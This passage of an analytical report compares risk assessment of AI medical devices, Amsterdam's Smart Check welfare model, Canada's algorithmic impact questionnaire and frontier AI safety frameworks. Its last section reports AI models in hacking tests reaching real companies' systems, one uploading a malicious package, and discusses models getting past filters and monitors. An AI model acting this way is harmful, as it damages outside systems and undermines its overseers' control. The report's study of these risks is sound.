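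Tinglong Dai, the senior author, told MedTech Dive that the lack of required clinical studies was one of the most important drivers of recalls, but the study cannot establish this. A company that skips validation may be careless in other ways too, and a company may have done a study that its summary doesn't mention. Devices validated prospectively also had no fewer recalls per device than those validated retrospectively, so the figures give little direct support to Lee and colleagues' proposal to require prospective testing.

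Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events and almost 99% of the recalled units. Their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall of other companies' devices (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The difference could also arise because these companies sell more units, or more machines with parts that can break. The analysis did not adjust for sales or for whether a device included hardware.

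*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the 903 devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), a median of 458 days after authorisation. The recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for software-only devices.

The raw recall rates also varied with clinical evidence. The last column of the table gives the researchers' estimate for a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported safety problems, with 95% credible intervals in brackets.

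| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated risk of recall within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2% to 12.7%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6% to 16.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6% to 19.2%) |

The raw recall rate was about three times as high for devices without a reported study as for those with one. Ren and colleagues used a Bayesian model with more than 30 characteristics, designed to shrink weak effects towards zero. It produces hazard ratios, which compare how quickly recalls occur in two groups, with 1 meaning no difference. Most of the gap disappears in the model's estimates, and the intervals overlap almost completely.

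| Characteristic | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Software combined with hardware | 4.45 | 1.92 to 10.66 |
| Safety notice in Europe but no MAUDE report | 4.28 | 1.01 to 13.10 |
| Reported problems with how people used the device | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 |
| Both a European notice and a MAUDE report | 2.77 | 0.87 to 14.28 |
| No information on clinical studies | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

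The last three intervals include 1, so these data are compatible with no effect. Ren and colleagues still describe missing study information as increasing risk, because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. That standard allows up to a one in five chance that a factor makes no difference or lowers risk.

The model may also underestimate the value of clinical studies because it adjusts for reported problems such as misuse and faulty output. If the lack of a study leads to such problems, and they lead to a recall, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. With 43 recalls and so many characteristics, no method could separate these influences well.

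The two studies cover mostly the same devices, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Together they show that recalls are more common among devices without reported clinical evidence, but not how much of the difference comes from hardware, sales and the kind of company.

### Three devices tested on patients' health

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched FDA summaries, the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov and the medical database PubMed for evidence on every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

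| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered clinical trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial of an outcome that matters to patients | 3 | 0.2% |

The last row counts a trial only if its main measure was an outcome such as survival, serious illness, quality of life or ability to function. Of the 34 trials, 28 mainly measured accuracy or another indirect indicator, and three measured the process of care, such as staff time saved. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three trials.

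The count of three is probably too low. The researchers found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, and could not open all of the summaries. They could also have missed a university's trial of a device already on sale, or a company's unpublished study. But even if they missed nine out of ten such trials, only about 2% of the devices would have been tested in this way. They did not compare AI devices with ordinary ones, so the figures do not show that AI devices are worse tested than others.

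A test of accuracy, without a trial of whether patients live longer, may be enough for software that measures the volume of a heart chamber as accurately as a cardiologist but faster. The case for a trial is stronger when software changes who gets treatment, because it may be less accurate on a busy ward than on stored data. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of US hospitals had installed to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Hospitals used the model without FDA clearance, so it illustrates the need to test software on the ward but is not evidence against the 510(k) process.

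Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that companies gather evidence in three stages. Before clearance, a company would test its device on varied existing data and report who the patients were. Around the time of clearance, it would study at least 500 patients in ordinary care. Afterwards, it would run a trial with at least 2,000 patients across several hospitals and measure the patients' health.

A trial of 2,000 patients would detect only large effects on survival. It would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 6.5%. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% with the same reliability would require more than 21,000 patients. The manufacturer might also replace the model before such a trial ended, an obstacle Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge. A company could reduce this problem by testing a device together with its change plan, so that the result applied to a series of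 versions.

### What a recall measures

A recall requires a fault, someone who notices it and a company that acts. More recalls can therefore mean more faults or more vigilance. Suppose two products each give a wrong result once in 1,000 scans, and staff recognise and report one wrong result in 50. A product used on 500,000 scans a year will produce about ten reports a year. One used on 500 scans a year will probably produce none for decades, so its record will look perfect even though its error rate is the same.

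Recalls also depend on how dangerous a type of device is. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) examined 28,556 devices of all kinds. Devices with premarket approval, the stricter route, had a recall hazard 2.7 times that of 510(k) devices. For high-risk recalls alone, the ratio was 7.3. The stricter review is unlikely to be the cause, since the FDA reserves it for products such as pacemakers, in which a small fault can kill. Similarly, Spanish workplaces with safety certificates had more deaths than others, probably because certification was more common in dangerous industries.

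Even for high-risk devices, evidence from before approval has limited value for predicting recalls. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes research by Maryam Mooghali and colleagues on 193 treatment devices with premarket approval. Companies issued serious recalls for 35% of them, a median of 2.6 years after approval, but the main studies had followed patients for a median of only six to nine months. Most characteristics of the devices and their studies did not predict recalls.

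The rate of class I recalls did vary with study design. These recalls affected 33% of devices whose main study had no comparison group, 12% of those whose comparison group came from another period, and 6% of those whose study followed both groups at the same time. Serious recalls were also more common among devices for which the FDA had ordered further studies after approval (40% against 23% for other devices). The FDA may have correctly picked out the riskier devices, or the extra studies may have uncovered faults that would have gone unnoticed elsewhere, and recall rates can't show which explanation is right.

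The FDA says that fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices have a class I or II recall in any year. If 2% had a first recall each year, the total would reach almost 10% after five years, so the 8.2% that Lee and colleagues estimated for AI devices is not obviously unusual, although the definitions differ. Both figures can miss safety problems. Software that is slightly less accurate for some patients can stay on sale for years without a recall, because no single result looks like a malfunction.

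### Devices approved first in Europe or first in the US

Comparing two regulators is another way to see whether stricter review predicts fewer problems. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, 2016) followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received the European CE mark between 2005 and 2010. Notified bodies, including the one that certified PIP's breast implants, then generally asked whether a device worked as intended and was likely to be safe, while the FDA required clinical trials for high-risk devices.

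By January 2016, authorities or manufacturers had issued safety alerts or recalls for 62 of the 232 devices approved first in the EU (27%) and 11 of the 77 approved first in the US (14%). After adjusting for time, medical field, type of approval and company size, Hwang and colleagues estimated that the EU-first devices had 2.9 times the hazard of an alert or recall (confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

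Some of this difference may be a selection effect, because companies choose where to launch and may take less proven devices to Europe first. The EU-first group also includes 103 devices that the US had not approved. The US-first group contains only devices that later reached Europe, so it leaves out any that failed in the US and never reached Europe. A company that launches in Europe first may also find and fix early faults there before applying to the FDA.

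Differences in reporting probably have the opposite effect. Hwang told TCTMD, a cardiology news service, that European safety data were hard to find, so the researchers may have missed some European alerts. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of earlier research, describes an attempt to get details from the makers of 192 devices recalled or withdrawn in the UK, but only four manufacturers supplied them.

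American patients waited longer than Europeans for devices, and TCTMD reports a median gap of about three years for those needing new premarket approval. But earlier approval in Europe did not always mean earlier use. Hwang cited research by Matthew Grennan and colleagues suggesting that European doctors hardly used devices approved before a clinical trial, and that sales rose once results appeared. He therefore questioned whether the European approach was good for business or patients.

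The result gives little support to 510(k). Of the devices in the study that the US approved, 58% went through premarket approval or a supplement to an earlier approval, and for 510(k) devices the median gap between the two markets was only a month. Almost all AI devices use 510(k), so they do not undergo the strict American review that might explain the difference. The EU has also tightened its rules for medical devices since the study.

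### Evidence that would make clearance more informative

A hospital can conclude from clearance that a device performed about as well as an older one in the tests the FDA saw. Clearance is also modest evidence that the device will avoid a recall, since about 92% of AI devices do so for five years. Researchers do not know how much of that is due to the review, because companies cannot legally sell uncleared devices for the same purposes, so there is no comparison group. Clearance predicts very little about whether patients will be healthier.

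The easiest improvement would be to publish more of what the FDA already receives, including results for each age group, sex and hospital. Outsiders could find the many faults in New York's bias audits because the audits were published. Publication would also show whether the devices with "no information" in the study by Ren and colleagues had been tested.

Better monitoring after clearance would probably add more than a larger study beforehand, since the devices change and hospitals use them on different patients. Manufacturers could report how many scans each version has analyzed, so that complaints could be measured as a rate. Hospitals could compare a random sample of the software's results with the diagnoses patients eventually received. Such checks would resemble the unannounced repeat measurements in Gujarat and would detect a gradual loss of accuracy that never causes a recall.

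Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances should lapse unless the company supplies confirming data, and Dai has proposed a five-year limit. Because recalls are most common in the first year, an initial check after 12 months would be more useful, with another whenever updates made under a change plan have substantially altered the model. For devices that influence treatment, the check should include a study with a comparison group. The findings on class I recalls suggest that such studies help identify the most dangerous faults, even though most other pre-approval evidence predicted little.

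The FDA has a chance to set such requirements for generative AI, which produces text or images and can answer questions its developers never tested. Equivalence is harder to show for these products because they have no fixed set of answers to compare. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that covers evaluation before release and monitoring afterwards. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports the FDA's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do, but wants the framework refined. Patients, doctors and companies sent hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026) in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, and the agency has not yet decided what evidence it will require.

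## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and impact assessment in government

Very few AI medical devices go through a trial that measures patients' health, but Amsterdam ran a live trial of Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023 after seeing the results. It had relied on risk assessment throughout and had no certificate or regulator's approval. Canada's federal government also assesses the risks of its automated systems, but uses a questionnaire that produces a score.

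### What Smart Check was for

The Dutch national government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to avoid a repeat with Smart Check, the welfare fraud model it began designing in 2019. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project together, and their findings appear in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

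In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced. Payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The Smart Check model was supposed to take over the caseworker's screening, flag fewer people and be right more often. The city expected it to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), applicants who receive too much have to pay it back, so catching mistakes early could help them too.

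### The model and its reviewers

The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that lets people see how each input affects a prediction. The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets, past benefits and the number of registered addresses. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to investigators, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The final model did not use gender, nationality or age, and the developers tried to avoid indirect indicators of ethnicity such as postal codes.

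Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. City staff had decided whom to investigate and how to label the outcomes, so the model could learn their prejudices along with real signs of error. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on data with this imbalance is likely to flag too many people.

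*Researchworthiness*, the public entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, lists assessments of data protection, human rights, AI risks and information security. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

City staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, in the autumn of 2021. In March 2022 the council advised them to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the council objected to treating year of birth as a sign of fraud and to using algorithms on citizens without democratic control. It also considered the use of personal data disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables but went ahead with the plan.

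The council's point about proportion rests partly on arithmetic. Of 1,000 applications, about 30 would be fraudulent. If the model flagged 70, roughly the caseworkers' rate, at least 40 of those applicants would be innocent of fraud. Some of the 40 might have made honest mistakes worth correcting, and the city counted finding those mistakes as a success.

### Bias before the pilot

In May 2022 the city ran the first version of the model on applications from the previous year. Staff reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

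How biased the model looks depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original version.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

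The first row shows the comparison used in New York's impact ratios. By the third measure, Dutch applicants fared worse, because the model's flags on them were more likely to be mistaken. The city chose the second measure, reasoning that the harm lay in needless investigations and that every group should bear an equal share of them.

That choice is defensible, but it leaves an inequality. The figures imply that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. For each group, the second measure is the fourth multiplied by this percentage, so a model that makes any false accusations cannot equalise both measures. If the second were equal, non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would still be about 1.3 times as likely to face an investigation as Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong.

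The developers corrected the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western ones. They did the opposite for the rest. After this, the share of wrongly flagged applicants was almost the same for both groups. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap in the third measure grew, and so did a gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not tested for.

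The city had also checked its own caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before automating a task, and found that the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Before the pilot, the register entry stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### What the live pilot showed

The pilot in mid-2023 covered nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. One employee checked each flag, another investigated and a third decided on the benefit.

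| | Original model, old applications | Reweighted model, old applications | Reweighted model, live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Roughly equal | Dutch |
| Sex wrongly flagged more often | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

The model's bias had reversed. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The newsroom thinks the city set the threshold too low, at 0.56, which would have been easy to correct, but it found the reversed bias harder to explain.

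The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The best way to compare the model with the old method would be to have caseworkers screen the same applications independently, but the journalists' accounts differ on whether that happened. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two.

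It may be fair to call the bias result "inconclusive." Suppose the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a rate 22% higher for women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. A longer pilot could have reduced the uncertainty, but more people would have faced needless investigations.

### Who could stop the project

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, though he accepted that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate and researcher who advised the city, recommended stopping the pilot. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended it, and the city council endorsed the decision the following April. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

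Smart Check failed to produce a fair model but largely succeeded as a risk assessment, because the city learned that its safeguards were insufficient in time to avoid adopting the model permanently. It learned this mostly from the pilot. Deloitte and the city's data protection reviewers had approved the project, and the reweighted model had done well in the bias test on old applications. The Participation Council and de Zwart had objected, but the city stopped only after it had results from real applications.

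The city had also decided beforehand what it would measure. Its goals for the pilot included better detection, fewer false positives and less bias, and the developers knew that a biased model would end the project. This made it difficult to explain away a bad result by switching measures afterwards. But the published goals did not set a maximum acceptable gap, so someone still had to judge whether 22% was acceptable.

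Groot Wassink had the authority to make that judgement and a political reason to be cautious. He told the council that he would have found an algorithm with enormous bias "very difficult to justify" and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. A software vendor with the same results would have had a commercial reason to continue, but the city was giving up only a tool that it did not yet depend on.

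Outsiders could check much of this because Amsterdam gave the journalists its code and ran their tests on the real data, which privacy law prevented it from sharing. Such openness is unusual. When the digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) asked the ten largest Dutch cities for the impact assessments of their algorithms, eight missed the legal deadline to decide on the request.

The assessment did not cover the harm of stopping, which sent applications back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that returning to the old process was also a decision. An assessment that can reject only the new system favours the old one, however unfair the old one is. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

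### Canada's scored questionnaire

Since 2019, Canadian federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any system that makes, or helps staff make, administrative decisions about people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

Answers about risk are worth up to 169 points. Questions about the data account for 55 of these, and questions about effects on people and the environment account for 52. The rest concern the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. Answers about mitigation, such as consultation, data quality and appeals, are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact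 level.

Each level has its own duties. The table lists some of them, from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it stood in 2024.

| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | None | Can be automatic | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | Can be automatic | None |
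| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | By a person | Head of the department |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | By a person | Treasury Board |

For example, a system that scores 95 risk points, or 56%, is at Level III. If the department has 62 mitigation points, the deduction lowers the score to 48%, or Level II. The system may then make decisions without a person, and the head of the department need not approve it. With 61 mitigation points, the system would have stayed at Level III.

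Departments also choose their own reviewers, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage a claims workload gives a risk score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. These scores put the system at Level I, where departments have no duty to commission a review, analyse the effects by gender or notify the people concerned.

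Smart Check would already have met the most demanding rule in the table, because a person made every final decision. This did not protect innocent applicants, because the harm came from the investigation before the decision.

### How an assessment becomes a form

A questionnaire is useful because it is inexpensive, makes every department consider the same basic hazards, and automatically attaches duties to the answers. Departments must complete it early in the design and again before launch, then keep it up to date. The directive separately requires them to test for bias before launch and monitor results afterwards. A department that followed every rule might therefore discover the kind of problem Amsterdam found, but no particular test result would oblige it to stop.

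The Treasury Board Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. A department that has never asked how its system affects disabled people can therefore receive a lower level, and fewer duties, than one that looked and found a problem. Amsterdam, by contrast, stopped its project because it was uncertain about discrimination.

Some answers record plans instead of results. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes a section of the Canadian form where departments state whether they intend to complete a separate privacy assessment. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported early criticism that a questionnaire might be a weak evaluation method and that its score left room for interpretation. Staff who want to launch a system also have an incentive to interpret the questions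 favourably.

Departments were slow to publish their assessments. Research Money reported that the first assessment, and the only one at the time, came from the Treasury Board itself. The Conversation's *The federal government’s proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* later counted only 18. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the officials in charge of the questionnaire call it a work in progress. The government's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed the timing of publication and peer review among the challenges. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), amendments in 2023 required departments to publish the assessment and the reviewers' findings before launch.

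In November 2025 the government released a register of 409 AI systems, some still in development. Many of them make no decisions about the public, and the two figures have different dates, so the difference between 409 and 18 does not measure non-compliance. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found in *Bureaucratic Silences* that 86% of the systems were for internal use. But civil servants would have used Smart Check too, so an internal tool can still affect who gets a benefit. As with New York's hiring law, outsiders can count the published assessments but not the missing ones.

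Das and colleagues also found that the register describes the technology but includes little about staff discretion, training or how officials handle uncertain results. They warn that such disclosure could turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise". Their study concerns the register, not the questionnaire, but a published score has a similar weakness because the public can't tell from it how well anyone investigated the risks.

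### Whether the system should exist at all

De Zwart objected mainly to the idea behind Smart Check, rather than to how the city had assessed it. He said the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and had still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". In his view, it is wrong to judge people by predictions based on other people's past behaviour, and correcting one bias leaves other biases hidden in smaller groups, such as migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

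Risk assessment tends to pass over this objection because assessors usually start with a proposed system and ask how to make it acceptable. Canada's form does include a question about why a department wants to automate a decision, but the answers lead to a level and a list of duties, and none of the possible scores means that the department should drop the idea. At the two highest levels, an official or the Treasury Board can still refuse approval.

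Elisabeth IJmker, a member of Amsterdam's city council, learned of Smart Check only in the month its pilot was due to start, though it had been in development for years. She felt that officials were informing the council rather than consulting it. She wanted a debate about when profiling is justified, which she called "something you cannot put into a checkbox", and about whether the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents.

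Supporters of such systems reply that caseworkers make the same kind of judgement, often with less scrutiny. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. This is a good argument against comparing Smart Check with a perfectly fair process, but it assumes that somebody must screen every applicant for possible fraud. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing process also discriminated. She and other advocates wanted the city to address the cost of living, the burden of documenting every change in circumstances and officials' distrust of recipients.

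Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* leaves open whether some uses of AI are incompatible with human rights. The pilot could not have answered that question. If the model had treated every group equally and found more errors, it would have met the city's goals, but the council's objection to processing everyone's data to find a few fraudsters would have been just as strong. An elected council could decide the question before development begins, when the idea is still easy to reject. It could also consider other uses for the technology, such as De Zwart's suggestion of an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

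## Risk assessment by the leading AI companies

The companies that build the most advanced AI models also assess their own risks, but their income depends on releasing the models, whereas Amsterdam had no product to sell when it dropped Smart Check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that sets out the dangers the company looks for and what it will do if it finds one. In 2026 models from all three companies entered other organisations' computer systems during tests, so outsiders can compare the frameworks with what happened.

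### How a safety framework works

The frameworks differ in detail but share a basic sequence. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists many of its parts.

1. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.
2. It sets a threshold, the level of that capability at which it considers the danger serious.
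3. It tests the model and tries to draw out everything the model can do, since a half-hearted test would make a dangerous model look harmless.
4. It matches safeguards to the result.
5. It decides whether to continue training the model, let staff use it or release it.
6. It monitors the model in use and repeats the assessment when the model changes.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

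OpenAI first applied the Critical threshold in 2026, to a model called Astra. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have reached Critical for cybersecurity, and it began monitoring all use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had tightened its monitoring more than three weeks before it was sure of the rating, as a company should when test results are unclear.

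A threshold describes what a model can do, not how likely harm is. The likelihood of harm depends on the safeguards, and nobody has defined "sufficiently minimize" as a number, so two competent assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to release the model.

### Safety cases and checklists

A safety case is an argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* cites aviation and nuclear power, where companies already use safety cases.

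A company using a checklist to assess a training run might confirm only that it has a filter to block the model's access to the internet. In a safety case, the company makes a claim, for example that the training run cannot harm outside systems, and must then show why the claim is true. It might argue that the model cannot reach the internet, and that monitoring would detect it if it did. Each of these statements needs its own evidence, such as the results of determined attempts to get through the filter.

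The structure also requires assessors to ask whether the safeguards could fail together, which a checklist of the safeguards in place would not show. In a hypothetical example, the filter fails in 1% of training runs and monitoring fails in 5%. If the two failures are unrelated, both happen in one run in 2,000. But a model capable enough to get past the filter may also be harder to monitor. If monitoring fails in half of the runs where the filter fails, both fail in one run in 200.

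A safety case is only as good as the people who write and review it. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models.

### The three frameworks compared

Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels. Google DeepMind therefore adopted safety cases for releases before OpenAI began applying them to training.

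| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which OpenAI is rewriting | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version |
| Thresholds | Capability thresholds, with safeguards recommended for the whole industry | High and Critical | Critical capability levels |
| Main evidence | A Risk Report every three to six months | Test results at release, and safety documentation for training | A safety case review |
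| If rivals are less careful | Separates its own plans from what it recommends for all companies | May adjust its requirements | Said in February 2025 that its adoption of the protocols might depend on others |

All three companies have made some allowance for competition. OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). It promised not to do so lightly and to keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". Still, someone who relies on OpenAI's framework cannot know which requirements will apply after a competitor's next release.

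### What California and the EU require

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that they became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with a very large amount of computing power to publish a framework and follow it. They must review the framework every year and publish their reasons for any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model, and normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

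The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems, whose rules have been delayed. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which involves writing a framework and sending the Commission a report on each model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

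OpenAI (2026) responded to both sets of rules in May with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal models that might circumvent oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and assess the framework every year.

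Neither law specifies where a company must set its thresholds. A company that sets a threshold too high can comply with California's law by following its framework exactly, much as a vendor can choose its own pass mark under ISO/IEC 42001. The law makes ignoring a published framework riskier, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep firm promises out of the framework.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

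Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If Anthropic could not build adequate safeguards in time, it would have to stop. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

Anthropic (2026) reported that its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models exist by the time the trials finish.

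Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped when it wrote the first version in 2023. A single company might also be unable to build the safeguards that the most dangerous models would need. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

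Anthropic considered defining the highest safeguards so that it could easily meet them, but decided that this would undermine the policy. It instead separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It now publishes safety goals, grades its own progress towards them, and describes the overall danger from its models in regular Risk Reports. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate.

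The first reason supports better tests, and perhaps more caution, but it doesn't clearly justify removing the pause. A company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous could treat it as dangerous, and Anthropic says it did so by adding the relevant safeguards. The third reason is harder to answer. If nobody can build the required safeguards, the old commitment would have meant an indefinite halt, and less careful companies could have taken the lead.

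Competition clearly influenced the decision. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." But Anthropic also had rivals when it made the commitment in 2023. The company also made the change before reaching the highest levels, where keeping the promise would have been hardest.

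### Tests that reached real companies

Companies test whether a model can hack by giving it computers to attack. These should be copies or simulations with no connection to anyone else's systems. Between July and September 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had attacked real systems.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to conceal their actions.

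Meta's case was similar, except that an independent testing company made the mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report that US congressman Lieu's office reposted. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

Companies ran these tests because they correctly expected their models to become capable hackers, but they gave too little attention to the chance that the tests themselves would do damage. The safeguards in their frameworks mostly apply after a test has shown that a model is dangerous, whereas here the danger arose during the test. An outside tester didn't prevent the problem at Meta, so hazardous tests need competent handling even when the tester is independent.

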